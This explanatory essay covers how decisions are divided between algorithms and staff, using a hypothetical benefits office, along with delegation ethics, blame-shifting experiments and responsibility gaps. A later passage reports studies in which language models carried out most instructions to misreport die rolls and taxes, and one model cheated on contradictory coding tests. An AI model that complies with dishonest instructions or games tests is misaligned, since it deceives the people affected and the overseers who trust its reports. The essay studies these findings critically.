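# Dividing decisions between algorithms and people: accountability, access to training data and the detection of unfairness

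## Ways of dividing a decision between an algorithm and people

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of computer systems to make or help make decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit, a loan or a job interview, and whom an inspector visits. Some of these systems follow fixed rules written by a programmer, while others derive their rule from thousands of past cases. In both cases people still do part of the work, even if they only choose what the system is for. Allocation is the division of a decision's tasks between the algorithm and people.

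The way an organisation divides a decision between an algorithm and people determines who does the work, who can notice a mistake, who has the power to correct it and who is accountable for the outcome. Being accountable means having to explain and justify the outcome to others who can impose consequences. Systemic unfairness, the unjustified worse treatment of a group across many decisions, is especially hard to notice because no single file shows a pattern. One hope behind opening these systems to inspection is that people would notice it more easily if they could see the past cases an algorithm learned from, understand how it reached a result and compare that result with similar decisions. How much of this they can do depends on which part of the decision the organisation has left to them.

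### A benefits office with 10,000 applications

A hypothetical public office receives 10,000 applications for housing support a year, about 40 every working day. A family that it wrongly refuses may lose its home. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives a decision on a statutory benefit as a standard example of a decision with legal effects.

A single yes-or-no decision on an application consists of six tasks. Someone chooses which past files to use as data and which facts about an applicant count. Someone also sets the goal. Paying everyone who is entitled, paying nobody who is not, and matching what experienced caseworkers would have done are different goals, and they produce different algorithms from the same files. Scoring then turns an application into a number, and deciding turns the number into an approval or a refusal. A reviewer may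 check the result and change it. Finally, someone hears the appeals of applicants who object.

According to Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), in the middle of this chain a model built on collected data produces a score, and a threshold turns the score into an outcome. The threshold is easy to overlook, but by moving it the office can refuse several hundred more families a year without changing the model.

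Even a service advertised as fully automatic relies on people to choose the data and set the goal, often at a software company months before the first application arrives. The EU's AI Act calls the organisation that develops the system the provider and the one that uses it under its own authority the deployer, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) adopts these terms. The benefits office is the deployer, and its staff may never have met the people who decided what the algorithm would look for.

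### How a model learns from past cases

Suppose the office gives its supplier five years of files, 50,000 in all, with the decision on each. These files are the training data. The decision recorded for each file, here "approved" or "refused", is its label, and the model is trained to predict the labels of new files.

In the simplest version, the algorithm counts past refusals. Caseworkers refused 3,000 (60%) of the 5,000 applications with a gap of a month or more in the payslips, and 12,000 (about 27%) of the other 45,000. The algorithm therefore gives a new application with such a gap a higher estimated chance of refusal than one without.

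A real model does something similar with dozens of inputs at once. It gives each input a weight, predicts the label of every training file, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After many rounds, the developers test the model on past files they held back from training. For each new application, the model then produces a score, such as 0.82, that estimates the chance that the office would have refused a similar file.

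The model can learn whom to refuse only from the caseworkers' labels. If they were right to refuse those 3,000 applicants, the model has learned something useful, but the count would be the same if they had refused many of them because nobody asked for the missing payslips. Testing the model on held-back files does not help, because the same caseworkers labelled those files, so a high result shows only agreement with the old decisions. The office could label files by carefully rechecking what each applicant was entitled to, but it would have to pay for the rechecks and would probably have them for only a small share of the files.

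Leaving out sex or disability does not remove the difficulty either. People who were ill or caring for a child may have gaps in their payslips more often than others. These gaps then act as a proxy, an input that stands in for a protected characteristic because the two are correlated.

### Five arrangements

Baum and Laux distinguish two roles a person can have when an office uses a model to make decisions. A person is a "gate" if no decision can be issued without their contribution, and a "switch" if the system issues decisions by default and the person can only stop or change them. If all the caseworkers were off sick, an office that used them as gates would send no decision letters, while an office that used them as switches would send every letter the system produced.

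In the most familiar arrangement, the algorithm recommends and a person decides. Each of the office's 20 caseworkers opens about 500 files a year, sees a score or a suggested decision beside each, and signs. The caseworker has the whole file to hand but may not see what produced the score. Poland's public employment services worked roughly this way between 2014 and 2019, when an algorithm sorted jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could override the category. But according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), the system presented its results in a way that made it hard to judge whether a category fitted the person, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without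 enough scrutiny, and their review does little if they approve every suggestion.

An office short of staff may prefer to let the algorithm decide and have a person hear appeals. Suppose the algorithm approves 7,000 applications in a year and refuses 3,000, and 300 of the refused applicants appeal. The appeal officers then read only 3% of the year's decisions. If they overturn half of the refusals they review, they still cannot tell how many of the other 2,700 were wrong. The error rate among those could be lower if applicants with strong cases are more likely to appeal, or higher if applicants who cannot understand the refusal letter, or have nobody to help them with it, do not appeal. Appeals also miss payments approved in error, because nobody appeals against those.

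An office can end up leaving decisions to an algorithm without having chosen to. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and generated debt notices from the differences. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many passed them on without proper review. The EDPS attributes this to internal policies and to targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

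In fraud control, the algorithm usually flags cases and a person investigates them. Suppose it flags 500 of 10,000 files and investigators confirm fraud in 100. One flag in five was right, but the office can't tell whether the rate of fraud among the 9,500 unflagged files is, say, 2% (190 cases) or 0.2% (19 cases) unless it also investigates some files at random. The training data for the next version of the model will have the same gap, because only investigated files get a label.

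Whether the investigator is a gate here depends on where we say the decision begins, a point that Baum and Laux make about such classifications generally. No penalty follows without an investigation, but the flag can do harm by itself. The Dutch system SyRI produced risk reports on people it linked to possible welfare fraud. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court found that submitting a risk report already affected a person significantly, though it had no legal effect. The court also gave weight to the entry of the report in a register.

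A fourth possibility is that the algorithm decides the easy cases and passes on the hard ones. The office might let it approve applications that score below 0.2, refuse those above 0.8, and send the 2,000 in between to caseworkers. This lets people spend their time where they are needed, but it works only if the algorithm can recognise a hard case. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that should hand over a file when income records conflict with what the applicant declared, or when no document records the applicant's hardship. It warns that automated systems often cannot assess their own limits, and that a system may register high uncertainty and still carry on because nobody built in a way to hand over. An applicant whose payslips stop because of a stay in hospital might score 0.9 and be wrongly refused without a caseworker seeing the file.

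The office could also reverse the order, so that a person decides and an algorithm checks afterwards. Caseworkers decide all 10,000 applications. Software then searches the year's decisions for files with nearly the same facts and opposite results, or shows that one team refuses 45% of its applicants while the others refuse 28%. This arrangement at least lets somebody look across all the decisions. But Baum and Laux point out that periodic review changes only future decisions, unless the organisation holds the results back until the review is over. And if the software learned what is normal from the old files, it will flag a caseworker who starts asking for missing payslips instead of refusing applications.

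The table gives what people see in an ordinary version of each arrangement. An office can always decide to show them more.

| Arrangement | Single case | Score | Reasons for the score | Training data | Other decisions | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommends, person decides | Every file, about 500 per caseworker | Yes | Only if the office displays them | No | The caseworker's own | Patterns across all 10,000 files; how past files got their labels |
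| Algorithm decides, person hears appeals | The 300 appealed | Usually | As far as the office recorded them | No | Other appeals | 2,700 refusals that nobody contested; all 7,000 approvals |
| Algorithm flags, person investigates | The 500 flagged | The flag, sometimes the score | Sometimes | No | Other flagged files | 9,500 files without a flag, and any fraud in them |
| Algorithm decides easy cases, passes on hard ones | The 2,000 passed on | Yes, always a middling one | Sometimes | No | Other hard files | 8,000 automatic decisions, including confident errors |
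| Person decides, algorithm checks afterwards | Every file, about 500 per caseworker | Only after deciding | Sometimes | No | Supervisors can compare all of them | Unfairness that the checking software learned as normal |

The training-data column may be the most revealing in the table. None of the five arrangements lets caseworkers see the past files by default, even though the rule was derived from them.

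### From air traffic control to levels of automation

Engineers were dividing work between people and machines long before benefits offices used algorithms. The usual starting point is *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), a report that ten psychologists prepared for an American government board. Generations of engineers have copied its list of what people and machines each do better. According to the list, people are better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. Machines are better at responding fast and with controlled force, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (which includes calculation), and doing many things at once.

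Read literally, the list implies that each task should go to whichever side does it better. In the benefits office, the computer would do the sums and the caseworkers would handle the odd cases. But Fitts and colleagues warned that nobody could foresee what machines would one day do. The warning was apt, because the list assigns inductive reasoning to people, and a model does the same thing when it derives a general rule from 50,000 labelled files.

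Their view of monitoring has held up better. They argued that people who watch a machine that seldom fails become bored and inattentive, and that a person who has not been following events cannot take over sensibly in an emergency. They concluded that "in general machines should monitor humans", which is close to having an algorithm check a caseworker's decisions. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, whose 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* the EDPS cites, added that designers tend to leave people with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. Caseworkers who receive only the 2,000 hard files are left with tasks of this kind.

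By the end of the twentieth century, engineers had moved from asking whether people or machines should do a task to asking how much of it each should do. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguish four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree, on a scale from fully manual to fully automatic. The benefits office, for example, could fully automate the collection of tax records, automate most of the analysis, and leave almost all of the decision to people.

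The scale is a clear improvement on a two-column list, but Baum and Laux find that its numbering hides a break between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the suggestion within a limited time, so it no longer needs the person's approval to act.

A more basic objection is that a system designed to combine the strengths of people and machines will not necessarily work well. The EDPS calls the assumption that it will the "MABA-MABA trap", after "men are better at, machines are better at". It quotes a warning by Crootof and colleagues that such a system can combine human slowness and bias with the inflexibility of software.

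These schemes also left out who is accountable for the outcome and who can detect unfairness. When Fitts and colleagues wrote about responsibility, they meant duties, such as which of two controllers handles which aircraft. They measured success by safety and efficiency, and listed technical feasibility, cost, training and maintenance as the issues they had not dealt with. Parasuraman and colleagues judge a design first by its effect on the human operator's performance, then by the reliability of the automation and the consequences of its mistakes. These criteria were reasonable for air traffic, where pilots, controllers and passengers all want the aircraft to land safely and everyone can see when it does not. A wrong refusal in a benefits office is harder to notice because it is filed like any other decision, and years later it may be used as a label to train an algorithm.

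Engineers have since addressed part of this gap. *Measuring human-automation function allocation* proposes measures for eight allocation problems. One is a mismatch between responsibility and authority, as when a flight crew remains responsible for a flight but the autopilot takes the important actions. None of the eight is unfairness to the people a decision affects. *Function Allocation for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Waterson, Baber and colleagues, 2025) proposes that designers dividing up a system also mark decision points, where someone or something has a choice of action, and responsibility points, where whoever made the choice identifies its consequences. Such a map of the benefits office would include both the person who chose past decisions as the label and the caseworker who signs the letter.

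## Choosing who decides as a moral act

There is a good argument that managers are accountable for which of these five arrangements they choose, whether or not the algorithm's decisions turn out well. The argument starts from exactly what they hand over.

### Tools, advice and delegation

Delegation means handing a task to another agent, human or machine, while keeping an interest in the outcome. A manager who asks a deputy to decide this week's applications has delegated, because the manager still cares how the decisions turn out.

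A caseworker who adds up payslips on a calculator is only using a tool, because the caseworker has already chosen which figures to add and what the total is for. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) normally reserve "delegation" for tasks more complex than a routine part of a program would handle, and they include the transfer of authority and responsibility in its meaning.

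A person who receives advice still makes the decision, at least formally. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) compares consulting an AI system, having it draft something and having it act on one's behalf, which give the user different degrees of control. It also cites evidence that suggestions change what people write even when they keep the final say. People can hold advisers partly responsible for a decision. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants shifted more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI one when a decision-maker followed advice. The gap was only two or three points.

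In Baum and Laux's terms, an office that uses its caseworkers as gates is taking advice from the system, while one that uses them as switches, who can only stop or change what the system sends out, has delegated the decision. A caseworker who signs every suggestion without reading it has also delegated the decision in practice, even if the office officially treats the system as an adviser.

According to *The Start Button Problem* (2025), a person who takes on a task from someone else normally accepts it and becomes responsible for carrying it out. When the task goes to a program, the program does not accept it, and the person who delegated it remains responsible for what the program does.

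How much an office delegates also depends on how precise its instructions are. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which deals with programs that carry out tasks from instructions in ordinary language, points out that a user who gives a vague instruction delegates authority over how to do the task as well as the task itself. Much the same is true of a trained model. An office that programs the rule "refuse anyone whose savings exceed the legal limit" delegates a comparison of two numbers, while one that gives its supplier 50,000 old files to train a model also delegates deciding what should count against an applicant.

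### The argument

The case for treating this choice as a moral one has three premises:

1. The division of the work settles who can notice an error, who can correct it and who can explain it to the person it harms.
2. Identifiable people choose the division, and they could choose differently.
3. They can foresee the effects of their choice.

People generally have to answer for the foreseeable effects of what they freely choose. If managers freely choose how to divide the work and can foresee the effects, they must answer both for the resulting decisions, including the wrong ones, and for the position in which they have put everyone else. For example, managers who let the algorithm decide and have people hear appeals know from the first day that nobody will read most of the refusals, even if every refusal turns out to be correct.

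### Two offices with the same decisions

Suppose two benefits offices use the same model. In one year, each approves the same 7,000 applications and refuses the same 3,000, and 200 of the refusals are wrong. In the open office, caseworkers see the reasons for every refusal and can reverse it before the letter goes out, but they reverse none that year. In the closed office, the letters go out automatically, and no one on the staff can see the reasons or change the result.

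The managers made their choice before the year began, so it can be wrong even though the two offices had equal results that year. A builder who bricks up a fire exit does wrong even if no fire breaks out. If a large employer changes the format of its payslips the next year and the model starts reading them as missing, caseworkers in the open office will probably notice that a run of people with steady jobs is about to be refused. The closed office will go on refusing them, perhaps until enough of them have appealed for someone to get suspicious. By then some of the harm may be permanent, since a family that has lost its home gains little from a decision corrected six months later. Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter controls on tasks whose effects nobody can undo.

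The offices also differ in a way that doesn't depend on luck. An applicant who phones the open office can find out that the March payslip is missing and send it, while the closed office can only repeat the result. People will disagree about whether failing to give reasons is wrong in itself. If explanations matter only because they help to correct mistakes, an applicant who was rightly refused has lost nothing. If an office with power over someone's home owes that person its reasons, even a correct refusal without reasons wrongs the applicant.

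The open office is not better in every respect. Its caseworkers could have reversed 200 wrong refusals but did not, so they are accountable for a failure that the closed office's staff are not. They could also have misused their power, for instance by reversing correct approvals of applicants they disliked. If caseworkers introduced more errors than they corrected, applicants as a whole would be better off with the closed office, although its managers would still owe them some other way to get a mistake corrected. Caseworkers must also be able to use their power to reverse decisions in practice. Poland's employment advisers formally had this power, but some of their managers forbade them to use it.

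Staff with time and authority usually correct more errors than they introduce. When they do, the closed office is worse because it exposes applicants to a greater risk and cannot give them an answer.

### Objections

Choosing who decides is also a moral act when organisations delegate decisions to junior staff or written rules, as they have always done. A ministry's rulebook, like an algorithm, can leave a caseworker powerless to fix an obvious mistake. A manager who gives a deputy sole charge of refusals and never reviews them has made the same kind of choice as the closed office.

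Delegating to a machine removes safeguards that managers get automatically when they delegate to people. A deputy can object to an instruction or mention an odd case in conversation, but a simple scoring model cannot object to anything. Organisation researchers use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without much thought. Tomašev and colleagues argue that current AI systems have a wide one, because they comply with any request that does not trigger a safety filter.

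The premise that identifiable people make the choice looks weakest in procurement. Suppose the IT department writes the tender, the finance department picks the cheapest of three bids, and a lawyer checks the data protection clauses. The supplier's software hides the reasons for each score by default, and nobody at the office thinks to change the setting. Each person at the office could honestly say that they never decided to withhold those reasons from caseworkers.

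But someone at the office could have asked for the reasons to appear on the screen, and someone signed the contract without asking. Anyone who has the authority to change a default and good reason to examine it makes a choice by leaving it in place. In the Robodebt case, staff may have drifted into passing on debt notices unread, but other people set the targets that rewarded them for it. An organisation can also foresee that splitting a purchase among four departments will leave nobody responsible for settling who decides, and can give one person that responsibility.

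A small council may be required by law to automate a decision and find that only closed products are on sale. Its staff then have little choice, and most of the responsibility passes to whoever wrote the law or designed the product. If enough people are involved, the result may be a responsibility gap, a harm for which it seems unfair to blame anyone.

The argument requires only general foresight, so it holds even when a model surprises the people who bought it. The managers of the benefits office could not have predicted that a new payslip format would cause errors in the software, but they could have predicted that something would go wrong sooner or later and that nobody in a closed office would be able to see it.

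A harder objection is that managers may have a duty to delegate. Suppose a careful recheck of a sample suggests that caseworkers wrongly refuse 900 families a year and that the algorithm would wrongly refuse 400. Managers who keep the caseworkers in charge because they like to have a person deciding would be imposing 500 extra wrong refusals a year. This objection seems right, but it does not count against the view that dividing the work is a moral choice. If it is one, managers must answer for refusing to delegate as much as for delegating.

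Still, an algorithm that makes fewer errors overall may make more for some applicants. Suppose that 300 of its 400 errors would fall on people with gaps in their payslips because of illness or caring, compared with 100 of the caseworkers' 900. Managers can discover this disparity only if somebody rechecks the files and has the standing to act on the results. An algorithm may be easier to inspect than a caseworker's judgement, but this helps applicants only if the office lets someone inspect it. The office can therefore have a duty both to hand over the scoring to the algorithm and to keep the results open to correction.

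### Delegating to avoid the blame

On this argument, the person who chose the arrangement is answerable. Yet others often do not blame that person, and some people delegate for this reason. Machiavelli advised princes to leave unpopular measures to others. More recently, an American consultancy advertised temporary executives who would make painful decisions and then leave, so that the permanent leadership could start without facing resentment over those decisions.

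Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested the motive in a Zurich laboratory. They put students in groups of four and gave each group 20 points, with each point worth about $2.40. The first player could split the points equally, five each, or unequally, with nine each for the first and second players and one each for the other two, the receivers. The first player could also let the second player choose. In some sessions, one of the receivers could then give up a point to take up to seven points away from the other players.

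When first players made the unequal split themselves, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from them. When they delegated and the second player made the same split, receivers took only 1.31 from the first player and 3.96 from the second. First players seem to have expected this, since 17% of them delegated when punishment was impossible and 56% did when it was possible. The gap is large, though each condition had only about 35 first players. After punishment, first players could expect 5.93 points from delegating, 4.80 from splitting equally and 4.73 from splitting unequally. In a version with ten rounds, the share who delegated rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second.

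In one variation, which comes close to delegation to a machine, first players could leave the choice to a computerised die that picked the unequal split 40% of the time. When it did, receivers took 2.98 points from the first player, compared with 1.31 when the first player had delegated to a person who chose that split and 4.64 when the first player had chosen it directly. First players could therefore shift some of the blame to a die, though much less than to a person.

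Bartling and Fischbacher explain the pattern by measuring players' responsibility for an unfair result by how much their own moves raised its probability. Suppose an observer puts the probability of the unequal split at 30% before anyone moves, and at 40% once the first player has delegated. The first player has added 10 percentage points, and a second player who then chooses the unequal split adds the remaining 60, so the first player's share of the responsibility is 10/70, or about 14%. If a die produces the same result, its 60 points do not count, because the measure assigns no responsibility to chance, and the first player bears all of the responsibility. Across their treatments, this measure explained 42% of the variation in punishment, compared with 29% for a measure of the players' intentions.

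The measure also makes the dispute over the benefits office more precise. If the algorithm is no more likely than the caseworkers to refuse wrongly, managers who delegate to it have not made a wrong refusal more likely, so on this measure they are not responsible for one. But they may have made it more likely that a wrong refusal will stand. If a caseworker would have caught one wrong refusal in three, and nobody can catch any once the office is closed, the managers who closed it are responsible for that difference. If an algorithm counts as chance, as the die does, they have no second player to share that responsibility with.

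Observers may be readier to excuse people who delegate to a machine. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, had 149 participants solve logic puzzles and then decide whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's pay. The delegate was either another person or an algorithm with the same error rate. The participants whose pay was at stake could then raise or cut the decision-maker's pay. When a mistake had cost them money, they gave the decision-maker 12.96 units on average if a machine had made it and 8.53 if the decision-maker had. Delegating to a person brought no significant benefit. The evidence is thin, because the result for machines is only just statistically significant (p = 0.041). Participants do not seem to have exploited the leniency, since they delegated to people about as often as to machines.

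Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, found that participants delegated a moral choice more often to an AI system than to another person. Across two experiments, 5,639 participants could choose between a $5 donation that would buy a mosquito net for one child and a $7 donation that would buy vitamin A for seven children, or leave the choice to another participant or an AI system. The researchers paid out one donation in ten. In the first experiment, 17% delegated to an AI system when they could, and about 7% delegated to a person. In the second, larger experiment, 28% delegated to an AI system and 18% to a person. People who delegated also reported feeling less responsible, especially when they had delegated to the AI system.

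In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI system said that it would decide better. The researchers had told them nothing about how it worked, and had trained it on the choices of participants who decided for themselves. The explanation these participants gave may be partly self-serving. Participants who could delegate to the AI system rated AI's ability to make such decisions higher when the donation was real than when it was hypothetical (2.81 against 2.63 on a five-point scale). The difference is small, but an impartial rating should not depend on whether the donation is real.

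### What people ask a machine to do

All these experiments concern choices that people make openly. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran 13 experiments to test whether people cheat more when a machine does the cheating. The experiments had more than 8,000 participants, according to a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the work (*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*).

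The basic task was to watch ten rolls of a die and report each result. Participants earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two and so on, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had to instruct a machine to report for them. The researchers varied how participants gave these instructions.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant chose | Honest participants |
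|---|---|---|
| The participant | What to report after each roll | About 95% |
| A machine that followed rules | What to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| A machine that learned from examples | One of three sets of training data: honest, sometimes inflated, or always six | About 50% |
| A machine with a goal | A setting on a seven-step dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

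The results were nearly the same in a second study, where participants could choose whether to delegate and about half did. Köbis and colleagues attribute the results to how morally uncomfortable it is to give each kind of order. A participant who cheats by writing rules has to type that a two should become a six, while one who uses the dial only has to turn it towards profit and leave the rest to the machine.

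The last figure in the table needs careful interpretation because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. People who picked a setting at random would have been honest about 14% of the time, which is within the observed range. Two other results support the finding. Between a third and a half of those who cheated did so to the maximum, far more than random choice would produce, and the main results also held when the researchers compared the average numbers reported.

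They then replaced the dial with instructions that participants wrote for a human agent and for a language model. Participants asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions. In the die-roll task, they asked for no more cheating from the machine than from the person. In a second task, participants earned income and had to declare it for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Here they asked for slightly more cheating from the machine, wanting it to declare 83% of their income, against 85% for a human agent.

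The agents differed far more. Human agents followed 42% of the instructions to cheat fully in the die-roll task, even though they lost money by refusing, while OpenAI's GPT-4 followed 93%. In the tax task the figures were 26% and 61%. Köbis and colleagues also gave the die-roll instructions to three other models. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Meta's Llama 3.3 with 79%. General reminders about fairness did little to stop most of the models. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls worked best when placed at the end of the user's own instruction, but someone who wants to cheat is unlikely to add one. In both tasks, human agents did not carry out the order more than half the time, and a manager who replaces a deputy with a machine loses that safeguard.

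Those models are now old, and newer ones vary widely. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave five models coding tasks with a contradictory test that no honest solution could pass. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its 120. Nobody had told the models to cheat, so this is a different kind of dishonesty, but it suggests that an organisation's choice of model can matter as much as its choice to delegate.

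Delegation does not always make people behave worse. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026) describes first results from a study by Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis. Participants were more generous when an AI system divided money on their behalf than when they divided it themselves. In three other games, where two players gain by cooperating, delegation made them less cooperative.

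It is unclear how far these findings apply to a benefits office. In earlier research, people who inflated their die rolls were also more likely to dodge fares and use deceptive sales practices, so the task does reflect dishonesty outside the experiment. But the participants could earn at most 60 cents, had no colleagues or auditors, and could see the correct roll on the screen. An official who sets up an algorithm rarely pockets the savings and may sincerely believe that the refusals are correct. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how often institutions act dishonestly.

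They are more informative about the effect of vague instructions. A manager who would never write the rule "refuse people who have been ill" could ask a supplier for a model that cuts spending by 5%, and get much the same rule. A follow-up experiment gives some reason to doubt that the manager would hesitate after seeing what the model would do. In *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues gave 788 people the dial from the die-roll task and showed half of them exactly what the machine would report at each setting. These participants tried out more settings than the others, but they cheated just as much. When the ends of the dial instead read "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating", the most common choice moved from the most dishonest setting to the most honest one. A manager might likewise set a dial marked "refuse more eligible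 families" differently from one marked "reduce spending", though that is a guess from an online game with bonuses of well under a pound.

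## Who answers for a divided decision

Suppose the benefits office refuses a claim from a woman whose payslips stopped while she was in hospital, and she loses her flat. Several people may have to answer for this, but in different senses.

Causal responsibility extends to everyone and everything that contributed to the refusal, including the caseworkers whose old decisions became labels, the model, and the hospital stay. Blame belongs only to people at fault, such as a manager who ignored a warning about gaps in payslips. Legal liability is a duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty, and the law sometimes imposes it without fault, for example on an employer whose employee injures someone at work. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify the decision. It falls on the head of the office, even if she had never heard of the case, because the council or a court can demand her reasons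 and overturn the refusal.

Someone who says that nobody is responsible for an algorithm's mistake may therefore be right about blame and wrong about accountability.

### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gives the best-known argument that machines can leave nobody responsible. The argument rests on the premise that we can fairly hold people responsible for an action only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to choose otherwise.

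With ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who meets these conditions. It lists what the machine will do, which transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows what a candle does, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Occasionally nobody is responsible. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, with a delay of 20 minutes, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Society accepts the loss and shares the cost.

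Matthias then supposes that the vehicle learns. It films each stretch of ground, records how hard the crossing was, and steers around ground that looks like the difficult stretches. If it falls into a hole, it does so without a command from the operator. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the vehicle collected the misleading data itself after it landed. Matthias makes the same point about lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office tower. They leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and missing the meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but could not have predicted this particular wait.

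Matthias argues that designers gradually lose control. A programmer who writes every line can find and correct every error. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read directly. A system that keeps learning while in use keeps changing, and it must make mistakes to improve. He adds that people often cannot supervise such machines, because the machines are too fast, have information people lack, or would cost too much to watch. He also thinks that society will not give them up. He concludes that, under our existing ideas, it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for a growing class of harms.

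### How much of the gap is real

The argument works well for a vehicle on Mars but less well for a benefits office, where each of its premises is weaker for a different reason.

The claim about knowledge depends on systems that keep learning, but the office's model will stay the same until the supplier trains another version. Nobody can read its rule from the weights, but Matthias accepts that people can work out how a network behaves by giving it test cases. Before sending any letters, the office could use the model to score 1,000 pairs of invented applications, each pair identical except for a gap in one applicant's payslips. If the office never did so, its managers have a poor excuse for not knowing how such a gap affects the score.

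The claim about control is true of single cases, since no manager chose to refuse this woman. But managers are answerable for errors that they can foresee in general, and these managers expected their model to wrongly refuse 400 families each year. Matthias considers this reply in a footnote and rejects it, because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. That rejection seems too quick. A haulage firm that knows the brakes will fail on one of its thousand lorries is responsible for the crash, even though it could not have known which lorry would crash. We can ask whether the firm had a good enough reason to run the risk, and we can ask the managers the same about the 400 families.

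People can also supervise a program more easily in an office than on Mars. One of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without a pathologist. It is used because there are no experts there, so nobody could check its results. By contrast, a benefits office that dismissed its caseworkers to save on wages had people who could check the results.

In *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, Montgomery (2026) concludes that software cannot bear responsibility, so responsibility stays with the people and institutions that designed the system, supplied its data, set its thresholds, bought it and benefited from it. This leaves no gap in responsibility for any harm that came from a risk they ought to have reduced.

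Even if managers test the model, keep caseworkers who really do read the refusals, and make appeals quick, a family may still be wrongly refused money it was owed. Perhaps nobody deserves blame, but that has always been true when careful people are unlucky, such as a doctor whose patient reacts badly to the right drug. The head of the office still has to explain what happened, and can still pay the family.

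The word "gap" also covers several problems that need different remedies. Matthias described a culpability gap, in which nobody deserves blame. In a moral accountability gap, the people involved cannot explain their part in the decision to one another, like the caseworker who has no answer when an applicant phones. In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation from an institution that has power over them. An active responsibility gap arises earlier, when people do not see that it is their job to prevent harm, or have no means of doing so. A compensation fund could make up for a culpability gap by paying families without finding anyone at fault, but it would not address the other three. The closed office, which can only repeat its result to an applicant, has a public accountability gap.

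The philosopher John Danaher has argued that we might sometimes welcome a gap in responsibility. In a tragic choice, every option wrongs somebody, and whoever chooses carries guilt and blame that no amount of care could have avoided. Handing such a choice to a machine can spare people that burden. The benefits office would face a tragic choice if it had 100 flats for 300 families in equal need. It is hard to see what would be gained by having a caseworker choose among them and bear the distress.

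But a lottery would spare the caseworker just as well, and everyone can understand how a lottery works. The argument also applies only to choices between equally good claims. A wrong refusal is not a tragic choice, because there was a right answer and someone could have found it. And even when the choice between families is tragic, the shortage of flats may be someone's fault, and blaming a machine for the choice could draw attention away from that.

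### Many hands and the nearest person

Organisations produced gaps of this kind long before machine learning. In the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described how accountability for computer systems gets lost among "many hands", because so many people contribute to a system that none of them seems to have done enough to answer for it. Splitting the purchase of the office's software among four departments had this effect.

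Knowledge can also get lost when a decision is divided. Suppose the supplier's engineer knows that nobody tested the model on people with long hospital stays, but believes a caseworker reads every refusal. The manager at the office knows the refusals go out automatically, but believes the supplier tested the model on everyone. The arrangement would be fairly safe if either belief were true. Neither person knows enough to see the danger, but they would discover it if they told each other what they know.

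Robodebt followed a fixed rule and did not learn, so Matthias's argument does not apply to it. The engineer and the manager are each fully responsible for not making the call, because either could have made it. In the same way, two lifeguards who both ignore a swimmer in trouble each commit a full offence.

In other cases, one person takes all the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that is built to collapse in a crash and protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator is held morally and legally responsible, which protects the organisation that designed or bought the system. Montgomery describes reviewers in this position as close enough to a decision to be blamed for it but too constrained to prevent it. The office's records will show that a caseworker approved the refusal, but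 not whether the caseworker could practically have done anything else.

Suppose the office cuts its staff until a single caseworker signs all 40 decisions a day. If a proper check takes an hour, the caseworker can check eight files in an eight-hour day without breaks and must sign the other 32 more or less unread. When one of those 32 turns out to be wrong, the caseworker will have signed it, despite having had the least say in how the work was organised.

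The receivers in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment mostly punished whoever made the unfair choice, but that player chose freely. The experiment did not test whether people would punish someone just as severely if that person had almost no room to choose. Anyone who sees only the signature on a decision cannot tell how much choice the signer had.

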